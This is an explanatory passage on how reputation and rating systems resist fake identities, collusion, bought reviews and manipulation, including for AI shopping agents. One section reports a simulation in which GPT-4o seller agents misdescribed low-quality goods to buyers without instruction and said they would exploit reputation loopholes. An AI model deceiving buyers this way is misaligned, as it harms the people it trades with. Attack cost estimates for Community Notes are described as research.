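The same trick works on a network of any size if the attacker can see and copy it, though copying all of it is often unnecessary. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function resists even attackers who can add only one identity.

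A function is symmetric if swapping two participants' places in the graph swaps their scores and changes nothing else. Trust need not be mutual, and endorsements can carry different weights. PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them, is symmetric even though it gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages. A plain average of star ratings is also symmetric. Symmetry rules out special treatment based on who a participant is, such as starting from a list of raters trusted in advance or giving extra weight to accounts that have passed an identity check. In the example, a function that trusted A from the start could score the two halves differently, because A′ would not be on its list.

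A function can also break the symmetry by starting from each buyer's own contacts, so that different buyers see different scores. *Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu, 2008) argues that untrusted parties can manipulate any score that must be the same for all readers, but that personal scores need not have this weakness.

The copying argument also depends on false links being free. If every link required a purchase, B could still copy three traders cheaply, but copying a market with a million sales would be expensive. B would be buying from itself, though, so each purchase would cost it only the fees and taxes.

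### Who counts as one when the raters are software

Douceur could assume that each honest participant would present one identity. With AI agents, even honest users have good reasons to present many.

A hotel chain might have 200 purchasing agents, one for each hotel, that all buy linen from the same supplier and rate every delivery. The 200 deliveries are real, and the ratings contain much more information than a single rating would. But the agents may all run on the same model with the same instructions, so they could share an error, and a manager could change every rating with one order. Whether this amounts to a Sybil attack depends on how the reputation system counts the agents. Reporting 200 satisfied customers would mislead readers, even though the chain has done nothing dishonest. The system can avoid this by reporting 200 deliveries to one customer.

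A single user with a thousand agents is a harder case. If each agent installs the same free tool and rates it, the thousand ratings may provide little more information than one would, since the user, the task and probably the computer are the same. Counting one rating per owner seems fairer, but the system has to identify each agent's owner. Resource tests can't do this, because a user who can run a thousand agents at once can also pass a thousand tests at once.

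Limits on each agent's rank don't solve this either. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker can profit from the combined reputation of its identities even if none of them scores higher than the attacker did. For example, if every new agent gets $1 of credit, an attacker who creates a thousand agents gets $1,000.

Open agent registries mostly don't account for who owns each agent. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that users had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. ERC-8004, one standard for these markets, gives each agent a lasting identity and a description, and lets other agents leave feedback on it. This makes an agent recognisable over time but doesn't show that two agents have different owners. A study cited in *AgentValve* flagged most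 of the reviewers as possible participants in coordinated campaigns.

Their own proposal, AgentValve, also lets one client control several agents. It limits how much money honest agents can lose to all dishonest agents combined, rather than counting owners. A new provider can pay a fee to get its first link from a participant that the system trusts in advance. This combines an entry fee with a break in symmetry, and it gives whoever chooses the trusted participants some authority over an otherwise open market.

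Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give each person one credential. The computer scientist Traupman mentions an older approach, in which sites make new users pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, to stop automated sign-ups. In a market where the legitimate raters are software agents, that test would turn away the real customers. A credential could work if a person obtained it once and let their agents carry it. If one person ran a thousand agents, they would all show that they act for the same unique person, without naming that person, and the system could count their ratings as one.

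Such a credential would prove that a person exists but not that the person's agents are honest. People who post five stars for a refund and a few dollars would probably rent out a credential too, especially since they wouldn't have to order a product or write anything. The credential would still help, because an attacker would have to pay real people for each false rating identity, at whatever price they would accept. The hotel chain, however, is not a person, and if it could get a credential by registering a company, an attacker could register many companies.

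Privacy objections apply to agents as well as to people. Friedman and Resnick noted that support forums for diseases such as AIDS could not function without some guarantee of anonymity. They added that anonymity also benefits whistle-blowers, political dissidents and people who want to keep their purchases private. Friedman and Resnick's sealed pseudonym hides the user's name, but everything the user does in one community stays attached to it. If an agent does most of someone's shopping and rates each purchase, the list of ratings may be enough to identify that person.

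A one-per-person rule also excludes anybody who can't pass the check, such as people without identity documents. It also makes mistakes harder to escape. When new names are easy to get, a seller with an unfair record can leave it behind, just as a dishonest one can. If the name is permanent, the seller needs a way to appeal, and somebody has to decide which appeals are honest.

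## Collusion, retaliation and well-timed cheating

In collusion, distinct parties coordinate their ratings to raise or lower someone's score. Amazon sellers colluded with the reviewers they recruited on Facebook, but sellers can also collude by rating one another. If ten sellers each buy one item from each of the other nine and post five stars, every seller gains nine ratings. The payments largely cancel out, so the ring pays little more than fees, taxes and postage. The sellers would pass an identity check because they are ten different businesses, and they would satisfy a rule that only buyers may rate, but neither check tests whether the raters decided independently.

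Raters can also influence one another without any agreement, especially where each side of a deal rates the other.

### Praise and retaliation on eBay

Until spring 2007, eBay published each rating as soon as a buyer or seller submitted it. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries. About 70% of traders left feedback. If the two sides had decided independently, both would have left feedback in 49% of transactions (0.7 × 0.7), but both did in 64%. Sellers left feedback 87% of the time when the buyer already had, and 51% when the buyer hadn't.

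Part of this was an exchange of praise. After a smooth sale, sellers often wrote to buyers to say that they had left a positive rating, or would leave one once the buyer did. These messages helped get good sales on record, but they also gave buyers a reason to leave praise other than the quality of the goods.

Sellers retaliated against buyers who complained. When both sides left a negative, neutral or later withdrawn rating, the seller rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving a negative one, but about three days after receiving a positive one. Open retaliation made up less than 1.2% of mutual feedback, but the threat of it probably silenced many more buyers. Bolton and colleagues cite Dellarocas and Wood's estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions. Yet in a sample from eBay's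 American and German sites, buyers gave a rating other than positive less than 2% of the time.

To compare remedies, Bolton and colleagues had 192 students trade in a laboratory market for 60 rounds. Buyers bid for a good, and the seller then chose what quality to deliver. Buyers had no way to cheat, so any negative rating from a seller was retaliation. One group used eBay's open system. In a second group, each side rated without seeing the other's rating. A third kept the open system but let buyers add a separate rating of the seller, which the seller couldn't answer.

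| | Open | Blind | Open plus separate seller rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left feedback | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a feedback score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Change in total gains from trade | – | +16% (not significant) | +27% |

eBay chose the separate rating. From spring 2007, buyers could anonymously give one to five stars for matters such as the accuracy of the description, and sellers saw only averages. About 15% of the buyers who gave the lowest stars still left a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of those who also complained in public.

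### Hiding reviews until both sides have written

*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports Airbnb's randomised test of the blind design on trips that ended in May and June 2014. In the control group, Airbnb published each review immediately. In the other group, it withheld reviews until both host and guest had written one, or until two weeks after checkout (Boston University, *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*).

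*Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings under the new system, and attributes the fall to less retaliation. Milder criticism became more common, with the share of guests' reviews containing negative text rising from 13% to 14% and the share with five stars falling from 74% to 73%. Both sides also wrote more reviews, apparently because they were curious to see what the other had written. Airbnb adopted the system for the whole site in July 2014.

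These are small changes, and Fradkin and colleagues found that they did not reduce adverse selection, meaning that poor listings did not lose business to good ones. The laboratory market may have overstated the benefit because its sellers cheated far more often, and 44% of buyers' ratings there were negative even under the open system. Fear of retaliation is also only one reason for generous ratings. Employers in the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied inflated the scores they gave even when freelancers couldn't tell who had rated them.

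### Finding bought reviews from shared reviewers

Collusion can be detected from who rates what, because products with bought reviews tend to share reviewers. Their sellers all recruit from a much smaller pool of people than the millions of customers who might review an honest seller's product. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure*, used this pattern to identify products with bought reviews. They took the roughly 1,500 products whose sellers they had seen recruiting reviewers on Facebook, added 2,714 close competitors, and linked any two products that had a reviewer in common.

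The most useful measure was the clustering coefficient. If a product shares reviewers with products B, C and D, its coefficient is the fraction of the pairs BC, BD and CD that also share reviewers. Products with bought reviews tend to score high because the sellers of the products linked to them recruit reviewers from the same groups.

He and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. It classified 82% correctly using four measures of a product's place in the network, and 77% using the words of the reviews. With all the available data, it classified 86% correctly, catching 83% of the cheating products and wrongly flagging 12% of the others.

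That error rate matters more in a market where cheating is rarer than in the sample. Suppose sellers buy reviews for 50 of 1,000 products. The classifier would flag about 42 of those products along with 113 others, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. He and colleagues therefore suggest lowering a flagged product's search ranking instead of banning it. They also warn that bans would tempt sellers to buy fake reviews for their rivals' products to get them banned.

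The method also seems to work without known examples of cheating. When He and colleagues sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups, two groups with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the suspected cheats. But they identified the suspects with their own classifier, which relies on much the same network data, so this is weaker evidence than the first test.

A seller buying fake reviews can easily ask for different wording, but finding reviewers who haven't worked for other cheats is harder. The seller would have to keep recruiting new people or pay existing reviewers to rate many honest products as cover. Detecting cheats by the reviewers they share therefore depends on reviewers being scarce, because a Sybil attacker who can open a new account for every review would leave no shared reviewers.

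Platforms are also better placed than anyone else to run such checks. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, point out that outsiders, including regulators, usually lack the platforms' internal data. A shopping agent that reads one product page at a time lacks it too.

### Paying raters to be honest

Peer prediction tries to prevent false ratings by paying each rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's, so the platform doesn't need to know the product's true quality. Bolton and colleagues mention one such scheme, proposed by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser in 2005. As long as raters have no other reason to lie, the scheme makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by lying when the others are honest.

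Suppose half of all sellers are good. As in the earlier example, good sellers satisfy 70% of buyers and bad ones 40%. Ann and Ben rate the same seller. The platform pays each of them 80 cents if both post a positive rating, $1 if both post a negative one, and nothing if they differ. Ann expects Ben to be honest:

- If Ann was satisfied, the seller is probably good, and the chance that Ben was satisfied too is 59%. An honest positive earns Ann 0.59 × 80 = 47 cents on average, and a false negative earns 41 cents.
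- If Ann was dissatisfied, the chance that Ben was satisfied is 50%. An honest negative earns 50 cents and a false positive 40 cents.

Ann and Ben therefore each do best by telling the truth. But honest raters sometimes disagree, so each earns only about 49 cents on average. If they agree to always post positive ratings, each gets 80 cents every time, and if they agree to always post negative ones, each gets $1. Either plan is also an equilibrium, since anyone who breaks it alone gets nothing.

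With two raters and two possible ratings, no choice of payments can remove this problem. To reward honesty, the platform must pay Ann more for matching Ben's rating than for contradicting it, whichever rating Ben gives. It is then also an equilibrium for both to always post the same rating. The largest payment must be for matching on one of the two ratings, so Ann and Ben can collect it every time by always posting that rating.

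With more raters, the platform can withhold payment when all the ratings agree. Suppose it compares Ann's rating with three others. It pays her $1 for a positive rating if exactly two of the others are positive, or $1 for a negative rating if exactly one of the others is positive. Honesty is still an equilibrium and earns about 37 cents on average, while four raters who all post the same rating get nothing. But a ring of four can get around this by having three members post positive ratings and one post a negative rating. The three earn $3 between them, or 75 cents each if all four share it.

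To resist collusion, the platform therefore has to choose each rater's peers at random from a mostly honest pool, so that colluding raters can't choose whom they are compared with. It also needs good estimates of how often good and bad sellers satisfy buyers. In the example with four raters, a dissatisfied buyer earns only about one cent more by being honest, so a small error in the estimates could make lying more profitable.

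Bribes can exceed what a rater loses by lying. With two raters, a false positive costs a dissatisfied buyer 10 cents, while Amazon reviewers who received a commission got $6.24 on average. The platform would have to multiply its payments more than sixtyfold to match that commission. AI agents add another problem, because two agents that run on the same model may give matching ratings for reasons unrelated to the product, such as a familiar brand name.

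### Cheating on an honest record

A seller can also exploit ratings that were honest and accurate when buyers posted them. It treats customers well until its score is high, then cheats the buyers whom the score attracts. The seller needs no accomplice, so a search for collusion would find nothing.

A good record deters a seller from cheating only while the future sales it will bring are worth more than the gain from cheating now. Cheating is therefore most tempting just before the seller leaves the market, or when one sale is much larger than the sales that built the record. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports Cabral and Hortaçsu's finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before the sellers left the site.

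Lei and colleagues tested whether language models would exploit such opportunities as sellers. In their simulated market, ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. They ran the simulation five times under each set of conditions. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. An honest seller therefore earned $4 on a high-quality product or $1 on a low-quality one. A seller that passed off low quality as high earned $6, and the buyer lost $4. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying, then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

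In every round, the researchers also interviewed each seller about five known weaknesses of reputation systems. They kept these interviews out of the sellers' memory so the questions wouldn't affect later trading.

| Weakness | Choice that counted as exploiting it | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Sell low quality in the final round | 100% |
| Re-entry | Drop a name with many bad ratings and start again | 63% |
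| Initial window | Sell low quality before buyers know the seller | 43% |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to build a reputation quickly | 23% |
| Reputation lag | Cheat before bad ratings become visible | 16% |

These answers are weak evidence of what the sellers would do. Their sole instructed objective was to maximise profit, and for the exit question they had to imagine a last round after which the market would delete their reputation. The re-entry question described every seller as having a fraudulent past, whether or not it had one. Cutting prices to attract customers isn't dishonest in itself, and sellers in this market couldn't set prices anyway.

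The sellers behaved better than their interview answers suggested. In the runs with interviews, they misdescribed 26% of the units they listed. In a separate set of runs, sellers misdescribed 46 of the 357 units sold, or 13%. Every seller interviewed had said it would switch to low quality at the end, but the sellers in the interview runs together delivered at least 13 high-quality units in every round, including the last.

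Buyers in the simulation had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, so bad ratings never reduced a seller's sales. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated on every unit from the start, whereas these sellers were sometimes honest. The simulation shows that GPT-4o cheats without being told to, but it can't measure how well ratings restrain a seller whose sales depend on them.

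Lei and colleagues then added warrants. A seller could stake $8 on a claim of high quality, and a buyer who received low quality could pay $1 to challenge it and collect the stake. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If p is the chance of a challenge, cheating under a warrant earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars, which is less than the $4 earned by selling honestly when p is above 1/4.

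With warrants available, misdescribed units fell from 46 to 14 per run even though total sales rose to 462. Buyers' total gains nearly doubled, from $776 to $1,485, and sellers' profits rose by about a third. The stakes alone don't explain the drop in misdescribed units, because warrants were optional and unwarranted goods sold just as well. A dishonest seller could have skipped the warrant and kept the $6. The sellers may have been responding to the description of the warrant system in their instructions, in which case other models might respond differently.

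Warrants had mixed results under pressure. When the researchers posted a message in the sellers' chat about urgent debts, misdescribed units averaged 9.6 per run without warrants and 1.0 with them. After a message about a price war, the figures were 9.8 and 8.0, a difference well within the variation between runs.

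## Aggregation rules and how far false ratings move them

Identity checks, purchase rules and searches for shared reviewers all miss some false ratings, so some of the ratings a platform combines will be false. The rule it uses to combine them determines how many false ratings an attacker needs to shift the overall score. Statisticians have long designed summaries that a few bad data points can't distort, but these work less well on star ratings than commonly believed.

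### Four ways to combine ratings

Suppose 40 honest buyers have rated a product. Twelve gave it five stars, 16 gave four, 6 gave three, 4 gave two and 2 gave one. A platform could combine these ratings in several ways:

- The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by their number, here 152/40 = 3.8.
- The median is the middle rating when all are in order, or the point halfway between the two middle ones. Here both middle ratings are fours, so the median is 4.
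- The 10% trimmed mean drops the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the ratings and averages the rest. Without the four lowest and the four highest, the average is about 3.94.
- A Bayesian average mixes in a fixed number of imaginary ratings at a typical value, called the prior. With 20 imaginary ratings of 3.5, the product scores (70 + 152)/60 = 3.7.

The usual measure of a rule's resistance is its breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can push its result to an arbitrary value. If ratings could be any number, one absurd rating could move the mean anywhere, so the mean's breakdown point is 0. ERC-8004, the standard for agent identities, comes close to allowing this, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single record could move an agent's average to almost any value. A Bayesian average also has a breakdown point of 0,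 because the imaginary ratings it adds dilute an absurd value without limiting it. The 10% trimmed mean has a breakdown point of 10%, and the median has one of 50%. *Aggregating Reputation Feedback* (Garcin, Faltings and Jurca, 2009) explains that no rule can do better than 50%, because beyond that point the false ratings are the majority and the honest ones can't be identified from the numbers alone.

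### How many false fives it takes

On a five-star scale, an attacker who wants a higher mean can do no better than add fives. Suppose a product has n ratings with mean m, the scale ends at v, and the attacker wants to reach a target t. After k false ratings of v, the mean is (nm + kv)/(n + k). Setting this equal to t and solving for k gives

k = n(t − m)/(v − t), rounded up

Raising the example's mean from 3.8 to 4.5 takes 40 × 0.7/0.5 = 56 false fives. They would cost about $1,090 at the $19.40 per review that the Amazon seller paid in the earlier example, or $2.80 if posting is free and the accounts cost 5 cents per rating. The number of false fives needed rises steeply near the top of the scale, from 20 for a mean of 4.2 to 200 for a mean of 4.8.

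Lowering a product's mean rating often takes fewer false ratings than raising it, because a well-rated product's mean is further from one star than from five. Garcin and colleagues calculated that 17 one-star ratings are enough to lower a hotel with 100 ratings from a mean of 4.5 to 4. The hotel would then need 119 new five-star ratings to get back to 4.5.

The four rules respond very differently to false fives:

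| Rule | Breakdown point | Score from honest ratings | Score with 20 false fives | False fives needed to reach 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | 0 | 3.70 | 4.03 | 96 |
| Mean | 0 | 3.80 | 4.20 | 56 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 10% | 3.94 | 4.42 | 28 |
| Median | 50% | 4 | 5 | 16 |

In this example, the rules with higher breakdown points are easier to push to 4.5.

### Why resisting extreme values can backfire

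Trimming protects against values far from the rest of the data, but a false five looks exactly like the twelve honest fives. With 20 false fives there are 60 ratings, so the trimmed mean drops six from each end. The six dropped from the top are all fives, so at least 14 false ones remain. Trimming from the bottom removes every one-star and two-star rating, all of them honest, and these are the most informative ratings in markets with inflated scores.

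The first few false fives don't change the median, but a few more raise it sharply. Of the 40 honest ratings, 28 are four stars or lower, so fifteen false fives leave the median at 4. The sixteenth moves it to 4.5 and the seventeenth to 5, at which point false ratings make up only 30% of the total. Garcin and colleagues put the number of false ratings needed for a hotel with 100 ratings at 101, but that is the worst case for the attacker, in which all the honest guests gave the same rating.

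The median's 50% breakdown point guarantees only that it stays within the range of the honest ratings when fewer than half of all ratings are false. On a five-star scale, honest ratings usually cover the whole range, so this guarantee rules out almost nothing. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems*, a 2021 paper on ranking methods, notes that when an estimate is bounded, breakdown can instead mean reaching a bound. By that definition the mean is more robust than the median, because it reaches 5 only if every rating is a five. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) recommends that, where distances are bounded, analysts look at how far each level of corruption moves the result instead of relying on one breakdown point.

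Some evidence also favours the median. Garcin and colleagues took the 100 most-reviewed hotels in each of four cities from a travel site and added false ratings of 5 to each hotel until its rank changed. In Las Vegas, this took about 5 false ratings when they ranked hotels by mean and about 41 when they ranked them by median. In Sydney, where hotels had far fewer reviews, it took about 2 with the mean and 4 with the median. But the experiment stopped at the first change in rank, so it did not measure how far a hotel could move. Under the mean, a hotel passes its rivals one or two at a time, whereas a hotel whose median jumps from 4 to 5 can pass every hotel with a median of 4 at once.

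The median also removes a reason for honest raters to exaggerate. If five ratings average 4 and a sixth guest thinks the hotel deserves 3, an honest 3 lowers the mean to 3.83 and an exaggerated 1 lowers it to 3.5. Under the median, a guest can't bring the score closer to their own opinion by misreporting it. This doesn't deter paid reviewers, who post a 5 because they want the score to be 5.

Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or trimmed mean for ERC-8004, fixed limits on values, and a cap on each reviewer's contribution. This is sound advice against absurd values. Once values have limits, though, the cap probably matters more than the choice between mean and median, and it works only if the registry can tell reviewers apart.

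### When there are only four ratings

Many products and most new software tools have only a handful of ratings. Suppose a product has four honest ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 2, for a mean of 3.75 and a median of 4. It takes six false ratings of 5 to raise the mean to 4.5, but only two to raise the median that far. The 10% trimmed mean offers no protection at first, because a tenth of four ratings is less than one, so it drops nothing.

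The Bayesian average is much harder to move, and the attacker needs 46 false fives. The imaginary ratings account for 40 of these, whether the product has four honest ratings or 40. They also add 40 for an honest newcomer, who needs 40 fives in a row to reach 4.5, so they work like the dues that Friedman and Resnick described. If a platform used more imaginary ratings, attacks would require more false fives, but good newcomers would stay near the average for longer.

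Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, studied the extreme case, an item that no honest person has rated. One false rating then determines both the mean and the median. Their remedy pulls the median towards a prior. Adapted to star ratings r with a prior of 3.5, the score is the value z that minimises

(z − 3.5)²/(2L) + Σ|z − r|

Each rating pulls the score towards itself with the same force at any distance, while the prior pulls harder the further the score is from it. Allouah and colleagues proved that no voter can change the score by more than L, so F false voters can change it by at most F × L.

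With L = 0.05, a single false five gives an unrated product a score of 3.55 instead of 5. The product with four honest ratings needs 22 false fives to reach 4.5. The product with 40 honest ratings keeps its score of 4 until the attacker has added 26 false fives. Each further one raises the score by 0.05, so it reaches 4.5 after 36 in total. The score no longer jumps suddenly, though 36 is still fewer than the 56 false fives that the plain mean requires.

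Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos, uses this kind of median and benefits from its resistance to extreme scores. According to *Solidago* (2022), which describes the platform's scoring software, many scores lie more than 30 standard deviations from the mean before the final adjustment, which is far more extreme than ratings on a five-star scale can be.

### Weighting raters by their record

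All the rules so far give every rater the same weight. A platform could instead give more weight to raters who have proved reliable, but it would need a way to judge reliability.

One approach gives more weight to people whose ratings are close to everyone else's. This works while most ratings of an item are honest. After 56 false fives in the running example, the mean is 4.5, so a false five is half a star from it and an honest two is two and a half stars away. The rule would then give less weight to the buyers who complained. Attackers can also use the weights to decide whom to bribe. *A Robust Reputation-based Group Ranking System and its Resistance to Bribery* (2020) found that, under an earlier rule of this type, a rater is worth bribing if their reputation is above the average for the item's raters. The paper's own version, which groups similar users, was much more resistant. The simulations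 behind such rules may also overstate how well they work. *The effect of discrete vs. continuous-valued ratings on reputation and ranking systems* (2010) points out that these simulations assumed ratings could take any value on a continuous scale, whereas real sites offer only a few values.

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, judge raters by what happens afterwards to the person who receives the recommendation. Their "influence limiter" works like this:

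1. Ratings of an item arrive one at a time, and each changes the system's prediction of how much a particular user will like it.
2. That user later tries the item and rates it.
3. The system works out whether each earlier rating had moved the prediction towards the user's verdict or away from it, and adjusts that rater's credit.
4. On the next item, the system limits each rater's influence so that the worst harm they could do is no greater than their credit.

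A new rater starts with credit of c/n, where n is the number of false identities the designer wants to withstand and c is the total damage the designer will accept. Each identity can do at most c/n of net harm, so n identities together can do at most c, even if they outnumber the honest raters.

For example, suppose c = 1, n = 100, and harm is measured by squared error, so a completely wrong prediction has an error of 1. The system gives an item a 50% chance of pleasing the user, and a new rater wants to raise that to 90%. If the system made the full change and the user disliked the item, the squared error would be 0.81 instead of 0.25, a harm of 0.56. But the rater has credit of only 0.01, so the system moves the prediction to just under 51%. If the user likes the item, the rater's credit nearly doubles. A rater who is right every time has full influence after seven such items. With protection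 against 10,000 identities instead of 100, this takes fourteen items.

Under this method, honest raters lose influence while they wait, and the loss grows with the logarithm of n/c. Resnick and Sami proved that no equally robust system can avoid a loss of that order. No useful system can therefore withstand an unlimited number of false identities, because it would have to ignore every rater.

The bound covers only net harm over all items, so an attacker can earn credit by rating a hundred cheap items accurately and then use it to rate the profitable one falsely, much as a seller builds a good record before cheating. The credit also reflects only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction. Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker who knows the recommendation formula can post a rating that misleads later predictions, and the limiter won't reduce the attacker's credit for doing so. Finally,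 the system can't learn unless users report how their purchases turned out. An agent that buys a product and never checks the result can't supply the verdict in step 2.

A later paper, *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, addresses the problem that people may want different things. It describes a protocol whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even when the groups' tastes conflict. The protocol limits the damage done by each malicious user, so it would still be a problem if attackers could easily create many identities.

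### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking ranks items by agreement among raters who normally disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or not. Mohammadi (2026) recounts that the pilot version showed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, which let people promote notes from their own political side. X then switched to bridging, and Meta's *Community Notes* brought a similar feature to Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

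The method predicts the rating that user u gives note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this user is. The user's viewpoint, f_u, is a number on a single scale that usually corresponds to political left and right, and f_n is the note's slant on the same scale. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the others. The software uses matrix factorisation to find the values that best fit all the ratings, with penalties that keep the values small. A note normally appears only if i_n is above 0.40.

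Take two notes, and suppose that μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone and that viewpoints are either −0.5 or +0.5. Ninety people on the plus side call the first note helpful and ten on the minus side call it unhelpful. The line that fits these ratings runs from 0 on the minus side to 1 on the plus side, so it passes through 0.5 in the middle, and i_n is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The second note gets 80% approval on both sides. Its line is flat at 0.8, i_n is 0.5, and it appears, although its overall approval is lower than the first note's 90%. (The penalties would shrink these figures somewhat.)

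A thousand more supporters on the plus side wouldn't help the first note at all. But if seven false accounts on the minus side rate it helpful, average approval on that side rises from 0 to 7/17, the middle of the line rises to about 0.71, and i_n passes 0.40.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) simulated such an attack on X's published data. The attacker first gives each account a political history by rating existing notes as a person with a chosen viewpoint would. All the accounts then rate the target note as helpful. When 100 accounts rated 100 notes each, they ended up spread across most of the viewpoint scale. Fewer than ten added ratings could then move up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores past the threshold. That figure assumes some viewpoints more extreme than the simulated accounts reached. Within the range they reached, it was 7.0%.

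The estimated cost is about $30 per note, nearly all of it for ten phone plans, since X requires a phone number for each account. This estimate leaves out the ratings that build the accounts' political histories. At the estimate's rate of 5 cents per rating, 100 ratings for each of ten accounts would add $50, although the attacker could reuse the accounts.

They also found that an unhelpful rating can occasionally raise a note's score. If all the note's supporters are on one side, an unhelpful rating from someone further out on that side tilts the fitted line and raises its middle.

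Most of the team work on Community Notes at X, which already had other defences, such as looking for accounts that keep rating the same notes and requiring at least four helpful ratings from each side. After the study, X began recalculating each score using only ratings it had solicited from contributors, and it blocks a note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask. Peer prediction relies on random selection for the same reason. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of roughly $3,000 (calculated from the team's cost model, not measured).

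Attackers can also use false ratings to keep helpful notes from appearing. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests X's software on simulated raters. When about 12% of them consistently marked down helpful notes, without any coordination, only unhelpful notes appeared. X's software excludes raters who often disagree with its decisions, but at 12% the bad raters had shifted those decisions, so the filter no longer caught them. A coordinated group of about 20% could suppress every helpful note with a particular slant and leave the others untouched. If raters were polarised or chose notes by political side, as little as 5% could suppress most of the targeted notes.

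These thresholds are far below the median's 50%, but they are shares of all raters. X's data contained about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be around 138,000 accounts, whose phone plans would cost over $400,000 a month. The attack on a single note is more practical and closer to what a seller would want.

Bridging keeps some helpful notes from appearing even without an attack. In Truong and colleagues' simulations with only honest raters, about 1% of helpful notes failed to appear when every rater rated every note. When each rater rated only some of the notes, as on X, at least 30% failed to appear, and often more than 40%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared 1.9 million real notes and their 135 million ratings with data on political ideology in 13 countries. They concluded in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2026) that the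 method corrects too little of the most divisive content. Bridging also lacks a proven limit on damage like the influence limiter's. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that nobody has formally established what bridging guarantees, so researchers have to find its weaknesses by testing.

It is unclear how well bridging would transfer to products. Buyers of smoke alarms don't divide into two camps whose agreement would be surprising. The software would still find a scale that fits the ratings, but that scale might reflect price or writing style. Bridging could catch a careless group of false accounts that all praised the same hundred products, because the group would look like a separate camp. A careful attacker would give the accounts varied histories to avoid this, as in the attack on Community Notes.

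### What a formula needs from outside

Each of these rules depends on something the attacker must not be able to manufacture. Means and medians need an honest majority, and on a short rating scale they often need a large one. In the example, 17 false ratings out of 57 were enough to produce a perfect median. The influence limiter doesn't need an honest majority, but it does need a trusted record of which raters have been right before. Bridging needs raters who really disagree, and histories of disagreement that are hard to fake. A new software tool with four ratings from unknown accounts has none of these, so a formula can at best keep its score close to the prior.

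## How much weight AI agents give to ratings and popularity claims

A false five-star rating harms a buyer only if it changes what the buyer's agent does. Researchers have measured this mostly by editing a rating, or adding a claim to a product page, and counting how often the agent's choice changes. Cherep and colleagues concluded from such tests that agents treat ratings as "nearly decisive factors". A stronger version of the claim is that agents treat ratings as ground truth. That could mean several things, and each needs its own test:

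- An agent responds to a score if changing the score changes how often it picks the product.
- A score decides the choice if it outweighs the other things the agent knows, such as a lower price or a requirement the user stated.
- An agent never doubts a score if it gives a number that the seller typed in as much weight as one from a shop that checks purchases.

There is strong evidence that AI agents respond to ratings and popularity claims. Scores often determine which option an agent chooses, though this depends on the model and its instructions. It is much less clear whether agents take the reliability of a score's source into account, because none of the experiments below varied the information agents had about how the ratings were collected.

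### Choosing between two products

Cherep and colleagues built ABxLab, a test framework that intercepts web pages and edits them before the agent sees them. They selected 50 pairs of products from an online shop, each pair from the same category, with prices within 50% of each other and ratings within 10 points on a 100-point scale. The agent had both product pages open and had to put one product in the cart. In some trials, one page had an extra line under the title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a statement that the review site Wirecutter had named the product a top pick.

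The researchers placed each of ten such lines on the first product, the second or neither, which gave 1,500 trials per model. They then repeated the trials with pairs that had equal ratings, and again with equal ratings and prices. In total they ran over 80,000 trials on 17 models. Thirty people recruited online also made the original 1,500 choices, 50 each.

The table shows some of the results. Each figure is the gap, in percentage points, between the chance of choosing a product with the feature and the chance of choosing one without it. "n.s." marks effects that were not statistically significant.

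| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Extra line | Extra line, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81 | 12 (n.s.) | 56 | 9 | 39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 | 1 (n.s.) | 10 |
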